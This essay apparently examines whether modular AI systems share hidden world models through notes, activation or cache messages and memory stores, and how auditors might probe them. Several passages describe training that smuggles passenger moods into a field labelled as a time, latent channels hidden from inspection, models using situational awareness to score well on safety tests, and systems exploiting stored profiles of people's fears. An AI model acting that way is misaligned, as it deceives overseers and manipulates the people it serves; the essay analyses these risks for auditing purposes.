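The note holds the state, and the modules hold the rules for changing it. Someone who copied the note and ran the modules on an imagined second closure could predict what passengers would expect in that case, so the note and the modules together form a small world model. Boyd and colleagues describe almost the same kind of machine, except that each of theirs keeps its own memory, whereas here the modules pass the memory along in the note.

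An auditor who runs each module with an empty note will learn its rule but not what passengers expect this morning. Those expectations are in the note, which doesn't include the rules that change them. Magentic-One's progress ledger is a real example of such a note, although only the orchestrator fills it in.

### People working in relay

An early test of written messages used people as the modules. The research organisation Ought was studying whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them into parts that make sense on their own, a project described in its *Factored Cognition*. From September to November 2018, it had volunteers write programs in relay, an experiment Goldhaber and Evans report in *solving math problems by relay*.

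Each player had ten minutes. The first received a mathematical puzzle from the website Project Euler, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Players wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor, then handed both to the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work. That time amounts to only 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem. One of these players working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, so many chains stopped early, and the low number of solutions is weak evidence that relay failed. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison, and they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players.

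The longest chain had 41 players, who had up to ten minutes each, or almost seven hours in total. Their notes and code preserved substantial progress from one player to the next, but also a one-line bug that was still there when the last player finished. The bug was in plain view, but finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. Overseers who read a system's messages one at a time could have the same difficulty.

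One player later described turns that began with a ten-page document, and a few in which they spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and the earlier attempts. They made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which the player could write without understanding the rest of the problem. A narrow module would contribute in much the same way to a model that it does not contain.

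The comparison is limited because the players were programmers, who already knew a lot that the notes didn't have to explain. The experiment therefore tested whether notes can carry the state of a problem between people who already know the rules. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment was not very informative about the larger question, since the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

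Goldhaber and Evans also summarise *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, an experiment in which people took turns using a tool and could pass only limited information to the next user. Their strategies improved without a matching improvement in understanding. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged them from experimenting.

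In the discussion of the relay experiment, a commenter compared such a system to a bureaucracy. If everybody only does their job, an overseer can learn what is happening by following the official flow of information. The commenter added that training doesn't produce this by default, because members of a bureaucracy also have reasons to tell the boss what the boss wants to hear. Even so, the overseer can at least read the messages if they are in plain English.

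### The board inside Othello-GPT

Numerical messages are harder to inspect. The best-known evidence that they can carry the state of a world comes from inside a single network, Othello-GPT. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of Othello moves only to predict the next move, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes were wrong less than 2% of the time, and linear probes about 20% of the time. They then altered the activations to represent a board on which a disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on that board.

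In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that linear probes work very well if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect colours, while the network represented the board by player. *Excess Separability* cautions that a failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. An auditor looking for a human model between modules could easily guess the wrong categories and make the same mistake.

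Later work, including the findings about shortcuts mentioned earlier, raised doubts about how complete the board model was. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reported in 2025 that when researchers trained such networks further to write out the whole board, the networks' boards often contained errors but still allowed the right next moves. The networks seemed to hold enough of the board to choose a move, but not necessarily all of it.

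Othello-GPT's weights are the same in every game, so the current board can exist only in the activations that its layers pass along. The layers partly resemble the planner's modules, and the activations partly resemble the note. But the layers were trained together, so the later ones learned to use whatever the earlier ones produced. The planner's forecaster and notice writer were trained separately, so the writer never learned to use the forecaster's activations. The layers also pass on hundreds of numbers for every move, whereas the forecaster may send the writer only one. Finally, a layer is not a module in the sense used here, because its inputs mean little outside the network and nobody can usefully test it alone.

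Information inside a single network can also be poorly connected. The blog post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model treated the tower as being in Rome when asked about it, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome.

The post nevertheless expects more capable systems to combine information across their modules. An AI that plays chess and argues with people can keep two separate models if the activities never overlap. If it argues with its opponent during a game, each activity provides useful information about the other, because the argument may distract the opponent from the chess. The post also predicts that complex specialised systems that work together will develop a channel for compressed messages in a stable format. Anyone who worked out the format could then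 read every message sent through the channel. This argument is theoretical, and the post concedes that the evidence from existing models is mixed.

### Models that exchange activations

When language models exchange text, the sender turns its activations into words and the receiver turns the words back into activations. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this the language bottleneck. Several recent systems avoid it by passing numbers directly.

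Ramesh and Li (2025) describe the simplest method in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. They pause the receiver partway through its computation, replace its activations for the last token with the sender's, and let it continue. In one of their games, the sender reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and the receiver has to name the country she is in. In the other, the sender reads a tip sheet about three companies, and the receiver picks one to invest in. The table shows how often the receiver was right. In each test, the sender and receiver were copies of the same model.

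| Game and model | No message | Text | Activations | One model with both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, 3 billion parameters | 0% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
| Countries, 8 billion parameters | 2% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Tip sheets, 3 billion parameters | 39% | 74% | 90% | 100% |
| Tip sheets, 8 billion parameters | 54% | 86% | 96% | 100% |

So a single list of numbers carried a fact about Alice that the receiver could not have learned otherwise. The games were small, with 100 and 70 invented prompts. On ordinary benchmarks, passing activations usually did better than a debate in text and used less than a quarter of the computation. On grade-school mathematics, however, it scored 64%, while the debate scored 75%.

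Other systems pass a key-value cache, the numbers that a language model stores at every layer for each token it has read, to avoid processing the token again. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate one model's cache and add it to another's. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 41.0% alone, 49.5% with written advice from another small model, and 54.5% with that model's cache. Using the cache also took about a third as long as using written advice.

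Much of this gain may not depend on information from a second model. The small model scored 47.7% when Fu and colleagues trained it further without a partner, and 52.5% when they used a copy of the same model as the sender, only two points below the result with a different sender.

LatentMAS, described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), needs no training. Each model reasons by feeding its last internal state back in as its next input instead of writing words. The next model receives the previous model's entire cache, and only the last one writes an answer. Four models working in sequence this way were on average 2.8% more accurate than the same arrangement with text, and about four times as fast.

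In this design the messages accumulate much as the planner's note did. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) defines each message as the whole previous message followed by the sender's own cache. The receiver therefore gets a numerical copy of everything the earlier models read and concluded. If the planner's forecaster were a language model with access to staff emails and passed its cache to the notice writer, the writer would receive the contents of those emails in usable form. Drexler's proposal to control what a component knows by controlling its inputs would then fail unless the designers counted caches as inputs.

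### Has anyone read these messages?

Researchers have mostly measured the messages' effects and general shape. Fu and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the cache, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its numbers vary. After the fuser added the other model's contribution, the effective rank rose from 388 to 395 for the keys and from 532 to 560 for the values. They interpret the increase as a sign of richer content, but effective rank doesn't measure what the content is about.

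Zou and colleagues compared the internal states from LatentMAS with those that models produce when they answer in text. On 300 medical questions, the two sets occupied nearly the same region, which suggests a similar kind of content. The researchers also built a debugging mode that converts each model's unspoken reasoning into text. This comes closest to reading the messages, but an auditor would need to know how much the translation leaves out. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) explains that the cache entries from unspoken reasoning correspond to no token, so there are no words to check that part of the cache against.

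Ramesh and Li accept that a message with more information will be harder to interpret. They suggest translating an activation by the beliefs it produces in the model that receives it, but leave this to future work. Fu and colleagues list the absence of explicit text as a possible benefit because it could protect privacy, but it would also hide the messages from an auditor.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) provides the best evidence that a cache can deliver particular facts. They gave a sender in LatentMAS a list of four invented names with four invented code words, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With the cache from a list that couldn't answer the question, it got between 117 and 126 right, about what guessing would give.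 When they substituted the cache from another question, about 64% of the answers matched that other question's list, so the receiver was evidently using what the cache contained.

On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, a cache from a different question worked about as well as the correct one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found a more mixed pattern in smaller samples. Messages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 15 points, and messages from other problems still raised it by 8.3. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that modules share a model of anything.

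Cheng and colleagues also applied their test of private facts to the released Cache-to-Cache fuser and detected no transfer. This may be because the fuser learned from cases where both models had read the same text, so its training did little to reward passing on facts that only the sender had.

### How training fills a channel

Designers can specify a message's format without controlling its content. Suppose the planner's forecaster sends the notice writer an arrival time as a 16-bit number. The designers want whole minutes from 0 to 59, which need log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, so about 10 bits are left over.

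If engineers train each module separately, those spare bits are likely to hold nothing useful. Now suppose they train the forecaster and the writer together, with a reward for fewer complaints. Let z be the forecaster's message, θ the forecaster's weights and L the loss, a number that rises with complaints. Training changes θ according to

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z)(∂z/∂θ)

The first factor is how the loss would change if the message changed, and the second is how the message would change if the weights did. Neither factor refers to arrival times. The forecaster receives the hour, the weather and the positions of the buses, which partly predict how crowded a stop will be and how irritable the people waiting there will be. If sending 8.4 instead of 8.0 made the writer apologise more, and this reduced complaints, training could make the forecaster use 8.4 for irritable crowds. The fraction would then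 describe people's moods, although it was labelled a time in every document about the planner.

The engineers could round the message to whole minutes, which would remove the fraction. Training might then shift the minute itself, so that the message reads 9 for an irritable crowd when the bus will take 8 minutes. A penalty for inaccurate times would discourage this but might not prevent it.

Some of the recent systems learn their messages in this indirect way. Fu and colleagues kept both language models fixed and trained only the fuser to make the receiver's correct next words more likely, without specifying what the fuser should transfer. However, a shared reward doesn't guarantee useful communication. Ramesh and Li note that agents trained together have developed their own protocols, but that learning a meaningful language from scratch remains difficult. Zhang and Emu describe earlier experiments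 in which a sender's messages varied with what it had observed, but the receiver ignored them.

### How much a message can hold

Whatever training does, a message of b bits can't carry more than b bits. Let A be what the sender has, M the message and B what the receiver does. If the receiver has no other source of information about A, then

I(A; B) ≤ I(A; M) ≤ H(M) ≤ b

The last step holds because b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ messages. This lets us compare very different kinds of channels. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, describes models that produce text by gradually filling in a blank page and send each other 512 numbers of 16 bits each. The table's other rows with numerical messages also assume 16 bits per number.

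| Message | Size | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time in whole minutes | 60 possible values | 5.9 bits |
| 100 tokens of text | 150,000 possible tokens each | about 1,700 bits |
| Message between diffusion models | 512 numbers | 8,192 bits |
| Activations for one token in Ramesh and Li's smaller model | 3,072 numbers | 49,152 bits |
| Cache for one token in Qwen3-8B, a model used in LatentMAS | 73,728 numbers | about 1.2 million bits |

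A cache for a few hundred tokens can therefore hold hundreds of millions of bits, and its size rules out very little about its contents. The arrival time, however, can carry at most 5.9 bits, which is too few for a detailed account of the city's passengers.

A receiver may use far less than these limits allow. Zou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how models represent concepts, that text might need up to 377 times as many steps to express what Qwen3-8B's internal states could. But the small average gain over text in their experiments suggests that the tasks needed little of that capacity. Zhang and Emu report that compressed caches sometimes work as well as full ones, or better. Cheng and colleagues' receiver succeeded in naming one of four invented words, which takes only 2 bits. This shows that a cache can deliver a specific fact, but not that it delivers an extensive model.

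A small channel can still matter if the receiver already has the rest of the model. The planner's notice writer has learned from its training text how to soothe angry people, so one bit indicating whether today's crowd is angry is enough for it to choose between two notices. Limiting the channel would keep a large model of people out of the message, but the system could still use the one in the writer.

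The limit also depends on the modules keeping nothing between steps, so that any information carried forward must fit into the current message. If any part of the system saves old messages, the information in them adds up. An arrival time sent every minute amounts to about 8,500 bits a day, enough to record a good deal about how crowds at one stop change with the hour and the weather.

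## Can the model lie in retrieved documents and stored memory?

A system with storage can keep far more than fits in one message and put any of it back into a module's input. The transit planner's store, for example, holds years of notices and complaints. Like the shared note about the bridge closure, these documents don't compute predictions themselves. Whether the store and the modules together form a world model depends on what a module can do with the documents it reads.

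### A map from a list of words

Like Othello-GPT's, a language model's weights are the same for every input, but they can contain a general method for finding patterns that the input supplies. Suppose the planner's notice writer has never seen a map of the city, and the orchestrator gives it a log of a bus's stops: "harbour, market, school, market, hospital, market, harbour". One simple method is to find each earlier appearance of the latest stop and predict whatever came next. After "market", it predicts school, hospital or harbour. The method would work for any city, and all its information about this one comes from the log.

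Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a language model can learn a new arrangement of familiar words from its prompt. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid and wrote out a long walk that moved at each step to a neighbouring word. Llama-3.1-8B read the walk and predicted the next word. Because the arrangement was random, the model couldn't have learned it in training. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) repeated the experiment with 16 words. After reading roughly 1,000 words of the walk, the model gave about 90% of its probability to true neighbours.

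Park and colleagues also looked inside the model. They averaged its activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. As the walk got longer, the points came to form a grid with neighbouring words side by side. To measure this, the researchers used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the activations of neighbouring words move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

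In another test, they arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring. The ordinary week still dominated the two main directions, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth, but with enough context the model followed the new order. A plot of only the two main directions would have shown the ordinary week but not the order that was guiding the model's predictions.

The amount of context matters too. Models needed longer walks to map larger grids. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that on a six-by-six grid, a model with a short walk rated neighbours and non-neighbours about equally, and the gap between them grew with the walk. Testing the notice writer on a one-page extract from the store could therefore miss a map that the notice writer would build from a hundred pages.

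### Copying or understanding?

Arditi argues that the model needs no map. He attributes its predictions to induction circuits, which carry out the copying method described above. These circuits consist of two kinds of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use it to find what followed earlier appearances of the current word. Switching off the four strongest induction heads, out of the model's 1,024 heads, lowered accuracy from about 90% to 60%. Switching off 32 lowered it to about 40%, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid was still present in the activations after the induction heads were switched off, so the grid alone was not enough for good predictions.

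The grid itself may be a by-product of the copying. Suppose a circular bus line has ten stops, and each stop has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The squared distance between any two stops is then 2, so the vectors contain no map. If we add to each stop's vector the average of its two neighbours' original vectors, the squared distance becomes 1 between neighbours, 2.5 between stops two apart, and 3 between all other pairs. This one round of mixing produces a rough map of the line. Previous-token heads do something similar, because in a walk the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. Arditi tried one round of mixing on 16 random vectors and recovered the four-by-four grid. He concedes that his account doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since these heads work from the start of the text.

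Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it because accuracy rose slowly and then quickly, whereas copying requires each word to appear only once or twice. Arditi's evidence is more direct, since accuracy fell when he disabled the copying.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both structures in the activations at once, along separate directions. When they moved late activations from a grid run into a ring run, the predictions shifted towards grid neighbours, including pairs that the ring walk had never contained. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the grid walk probably included those pairs, so the model could have copied them. A second intervention is harder to explain by copying. They added a single direction to the activations,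 the average difference between grid and ring contexts, and it produced about 45% of the full shift, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. But the direction worked much less well on individual unseen pairs, and their version of the Dirichlet energy rose slightly with longer context when it should have fallen.

This dispute matters for what the module can do beyond the pairs it has copied, but much of it is irrelevant to a safety claim, because even copied pairs predict where the bus can go next.

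Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use a map they learn from context. They call a representation inert if a researcher can read it from the activations but it plays no causal part in the response. After showing the model a walk through a grid of words, they gave it several examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters scored about 40% on the four-by-four grid and usually did badly elsewhere. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled to do so when the walk came in a user's message and they had to answer afterwards, although their activations encoded the map about equally well in both cases.

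GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, some of the open models scored above 75% on the smaller grid, and the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. So a one-page route map in the planner's store may be a more usable model than a year of bus positions, even if the positions contain the same information.

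### From harmless records to a profile

Records about buses also contain information about people. Suppose the planner serves 400,000 passengers, and its store has three complaints from one account. The first mentions a stop that 1 in 200 passengers use, the second a bus before 6 a.m. that 1 in 20 take, and the third a broken wheelchair ramp that affects 1 in 100. If these facts are independent, the expected number of passengers who fit all three is 400,000/(200 × 20 × 100), or 1. Early shift workers may share a stop, so the real number could be larger, but each further complaint would reduce it.

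Predicting what this passenger will do also requires general knowledge, such as that people who travel before six often work shifts and can't wait for a later bus. The notice writer's weights contain such knowledge from training, but nothing about this passenger. The passenger's complaints are in the store, but they contain no rule about shift workers. Together, the weights and the complaints support the prediction that the passenger will be angry if the 5:40 is cancelled and will want to know whether the next bus has a ramp.

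According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), profiling people from messy text once took so much expertise that it seemed impractical at scale, but language models have changed this. In an early experiment, described in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models one Reddit user's public comments at a time and asked for three guesses about attributes such as age, income and place of birth. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the experiment covered 520 profiles and eight attributes, and that GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the score measures agreement with human investigators, who could have done the same work more slowly.

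*Beyond Data Privacy* cautions that many experiments of this kind use tidy text written to contain the attributes, whereas real activity is noisy and often unrelated to them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) used real Reddit activity. For the ten users who seemed easiest to identify, the researchers used the inferred attributes as LinkedIn search filters to narrow down who they might be.

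A model can also make such guesses from very little evidence. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a synthetic user mentions regularly lifting heavy weights at the gym. Asked to complete an encyclopedia entry about this user, the model wrote "Male" for the gender. This guess is a stereotype and will sometimes be wrong, but a wrong model of a person can still affect how a system treats them.

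### Profiles inside the module

Inferences about a reader may affect a module's output without appearing in it. Chen and colleagues' chatbot may have made such inferences, but the accuracy of their probes doesn't establish that it did, because Garg did almost as well on the same conversations without a language model. He reached 91% to 98% accuracy by counting words and letter sequences in the users' turns.

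The interventions are better evidence. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the activations towards opposite values of the attribute. GPT-4 then tried to match the answers to the values. With the more effective of the two sets of probes, it succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions. Those probes were slightly worse than the other set at reading the attributes, so the best direction for reading a user model may not be the best for changing it.

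Asking the module what it has inferred isn't a reliable substitute. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to turn a model's activations into descriptions of what it had inferred about its user. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, and their output predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to its activations.

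A profile stored as text shapes these internal representations, though not always as its author intended. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a system that recommends items based on written user profiles. Editing a profile moved the model's representation of that user smoothly in a consistent direction. The researchers then grouped 1,500 users by these representations and compared the groups with the genre each user reviewed most. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, was 0.0008. The representations followed the profiles' wording, which carried little information about what these users liked to read. A similar profile of the planner's passengers could greatly change the planner's notices without improving its predictions about passengers.

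### What assistants remember

The planner's designers would have to decide to keep profiles, but chat assistants with long-term memory already write them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of these users. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. The researchers found these requests by searching for phrases such as "note that", so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

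The researchers used GPT-4o to label the memories, and it labeled 28% as containing personal data as the law defines it and 7% as containing data in specially protected categories, most often about health. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive data unless the user asks, but 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories. These percentages are approximate, because GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of human annotators 74% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

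Fifty-two percent of the memories contained psychological information such as emotions, desires, intentions or beliefs. One records that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. That sentence is a small model of a person, written in plain English. Anyone who reads it can predict how the user might react to a suggestion to resign and choose words to calm or increase the fear.

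Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the ChatGPT memories they studied came directly from what the user had said, rather than from guesses. In conversations where ChatGPT saved any memories, it did so from only about 9% of the prompts. The researchers trained open models to imitate its choices and found that saving something from every prompt would have revealed even more sensitive information. The study covers one product and a small group of people, and other assistants may save different things.

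### A self-model on file

A store can also describe the system that uses it. Suppose the notice writer receives only the words "Bridge closed until Friday" and returns a notice. Its weights contain nothing about this city's planner, where the notice will appear or what happened after the last one. The orchestrator can add all of this to its input:

| Document | Invented example | What it supplies |
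|---|---|---|
| Documentation | "You write notices for the city's buses. They appear at 600 stops." | That the system exists, and the module's place in it |
| Tool list | "The route solver can add an extra bus within 20 minutes." | What the other parts can do |
| Log of outputs | "Monday: 'Expect delays.' Tuesday: 'Sorry, 10-minute delays.'" | What the system has done |
| Log of effects | "Monday: 31 complaints. Tuesday: 12." | What may follow from its outputs |

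The two logs meet both of Byrnes's conditions for a system to learn how its outputs affect the world. Two days are weak evidence, since Monday may have had worse traffic. Logs covering hundreds of days and many different notices would be closer to an experiment on the public.

The documentation also contains the word "you", which connects the module to the facts about it. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. This last condition is self-locating knowledge, and it is the connection that "you" makes. A man could know many facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he himself is Brad Pitt. Likewise, a model that knew how developers run safety tests would not use this knowledge to score well on them if it didn't know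 that it was the kind of model they test.

In the planner's case, a module does not need self-locating knowledge. Suppose the documentation is missing and the orchestrator asks for a notice that will draw few complaints. The log shows what tends to follow a notice like Tuesday's apology, so the notice writer can imitate that apology without any information that the planner wrote it. Removing every description of the system from its files would therefore not stop the system from choosing outputs by their effects, as long as the log remained.

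This self-knowledge is separate from any in the model's own weights, which is harder to measure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that early tests, which asked models about their architecture and training, were inconclusive. A model can also give convincing answers about itself by drawing on text that people wrote. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore tested 17 models with two games in which talking about themselves didn't help.

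In the first game, the model and a simulated teammate each answered 50 questions, and the model learned which of the teammate's answers were right. For each new question, the model chose whether to answer it or delegate it to the teammate. A good player delegates the questions it is likely to get wrong. After Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty, the models' choices correlated with their own uncertainty at no more than about 0.3 to 0.5, and the correlations varied between sets of questions.

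In the second game, Ackerman told the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its own first answer would always avoid repeating it. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies, such as answering at random, could not explain. Newer models generally showed stronger abilities in Ackerman's tests, so the latest ones may be more capable than these results suggest.

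A composite system could win the second game without this ability by looking up its first answer in a log. In the first game, the prompt supplied the teammate's record, but the model had to judge its own chances by introspection. A file of the model's past scores by question type would supply much of what it needs to judge them. Weak results for a model tested alone are therefore poor evidence of how the same model would perform with good records.

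No published work seems to measure how much of a module's information about itself comes from its prompt and how much from its weights. Researchers could ask a module about its abilities with no documentation, with its own, and with another module's. If its answers changed to match the other module's documentation, they came from the prompt. The source matters when engineers replace parts. Clearing the memory store removes the information kept there but leaves whatever the weights contain. If engineers replace the language model instead, the old weights are gone but the store remains, so the new model has access to the old self-model from its first task.

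### Is the store part of the system?

A composite system includes its storage by definition, but a critic could call that definition arbitrary, since a filing cabinet isn't part of the clerk who uses it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some external records do belong to a person's mind.

Clark and Chalmers's main example compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, who is identical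 to Otto inside the skin but has 51st Street written in his notebook. He walks to 51st Street, so the two men differ in what they believe although their brains are the same.

They list four features that make the notebook count:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

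They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. They also expect the internet to fail the test for most people.

The most direct objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns where the museum is when he reads the entry, as he would from a street sign. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be pointless to explain Inga's walk by her belief that the address is in her memory. Other critics object that marks on paper mean something only because people interpret them, whereas thoughts have meaning in themselves. Brie Gertler separates the argument's claim that processing outside the brain can be part of a mind from its claim that particular beliefs can be located there, which she considers more contentious.

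One reason for an engineer to prefer the longer explanation of Otto's walk is that it distinguishes what the planner would lose if somebody deleted the store from what would remain in its modules. But the Twin Otto case applies to the planner whether or not the planner has beliefs. Two cities could connect identical modules to different stores, one containing only timetables and the other ten years of complaints. Only the second planner could tailor its notices to people's fears, but tests of the modules alone would give the same results for both.

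Clark and Chalmers's four features are also too strict for a safety claim. The planner's past notices are fairly similar to Otto's notebook, since the planner wrote them and consults them whenever a road closes. The complaints fit the features less well, because passengers wrote them and some are false. A web page that the orchestrator fetches once hardly fits at all. Yet reading one page about a passenger's illness would be enough for the system to write a notice that exploited it. For safety, what a module can access and use matters more than whether it consults the material regularly or accepts it as true.

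A stored text that describes the world is not a model the system can run. The route solver accepts only numbers, so it cannot use the old memo about crowded trams. The notice writer can read the memo and warn tram passengers when the bridge closes. If someone had saved the memo's rule as a short program, any module with permission to run programs could have used it, including one that couldn't interpret the memo.

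The system's ability to use what it has stored may therefore change while the store stays the same. Suppose the planner has kept scans of handwritten complaints for ten years, but none of its modules can read them. If the city replaces the notice writer with a model that can read images, the system can use the information about passengers in those scans that same day, even though nobody has added a document to the store or trained any module on the complaints.

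## How can one measure what modules know only jointly?

As in the example of the rotating buses, testing modules one at a time can't reveal synergistic information, however much data an auditor collects about each. To find it, auditors have to examine several modules together, either by training a probe on all the modules' states at once or by estimating from records how much information the modules give jointly and how much each gives alone.

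### One probe for all the modules

Each time the planner issues a notice, the auditor records the internal states of the forecaster, the solver, the notice writer and the orchestrator, and joins them into one list of numbers. The auditor trains a joint probe to predict from the whole list whether the notice drew complaints, and trains a separate probe to predict the same thing from each module's states alone. The auditor then compares the joint probe with the best single-module probe on notices not used in training.

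*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a small version of this design inside one network, which solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers trained linear probes on each of the network's three layers and on all three joined to predict, for example, which box the network would move next. The layers aren't modules, but the procedure would be the same for modules.

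Accuracy percentages can understate what modules know jointly. Nine in ten complaints about the rotating buses come from the harbour route, so a probe that always answers "harbour" is right 90% of the time without using the complaints or the solver's records. A probe that uses both is always right, which looks like a small improvement. But each source alone gives 0 bits of information about the route behind a complaint, and the two together give 0.47 bits, which is all the uncertainty there was.

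A probe that returns probabilities can supply such figures. Let L be the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what actually happened, on new examples. Apart from sampling error, the modules' states M then contain at least this much information about the target Y:

I(M; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

If half of all notices draw complaints, H(Y) is 1 bit, so a joint probe with L = 0.7 bits shows that the modules together hold at least 0.3 bits of information about Y.

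### Did the modules hold it, or did the probe learn it?

Testing on new notices stops a probe from succeeding by memorising individual notices, but the same routes appear in the training and test data. If the modules' states reveal which route a notice concerns, the probe can learn from the labels that the harbour route draws complaints. It will then predict complaints well even if the planner doesn't contain that information.

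*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang) measures this effect by training probes on random labels. It defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random-label task. For the planner, the auditor would give each route a random label and use it for every notice about that route.

A joint probe needs its own control, because four modules' states identify a route better than one module's do. Suppose the best single probe scores 75% on complaints and 60% on the random labels, while the joint probe scores 83% and 81%. Accuracy on complaints rises by eight points, but selectivity, the gap between the two scores, falls from 15 points to 2, so the improvement probably came from recognising routes. Hewitt and Liang found a milder reversal between two layers of a real network. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly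 more accurately from the first layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's probes were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

The control can also be stricter. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls. The auditor of the planner could likewise shuffle complaints among notices about the same route, which would preserve the differences between routes but remove any other link between notices and complaints.

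For targets that are quantities, such as the number of complaints, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) measures how much lower a probe's error is than the average error of ten control probes, each trained on a separate shuffle of the true values. The reduction in error is one minus the ratio of the probe's error to that average. If the probe is off by 6 complaints on average and the controls by 15, the reduction is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6.

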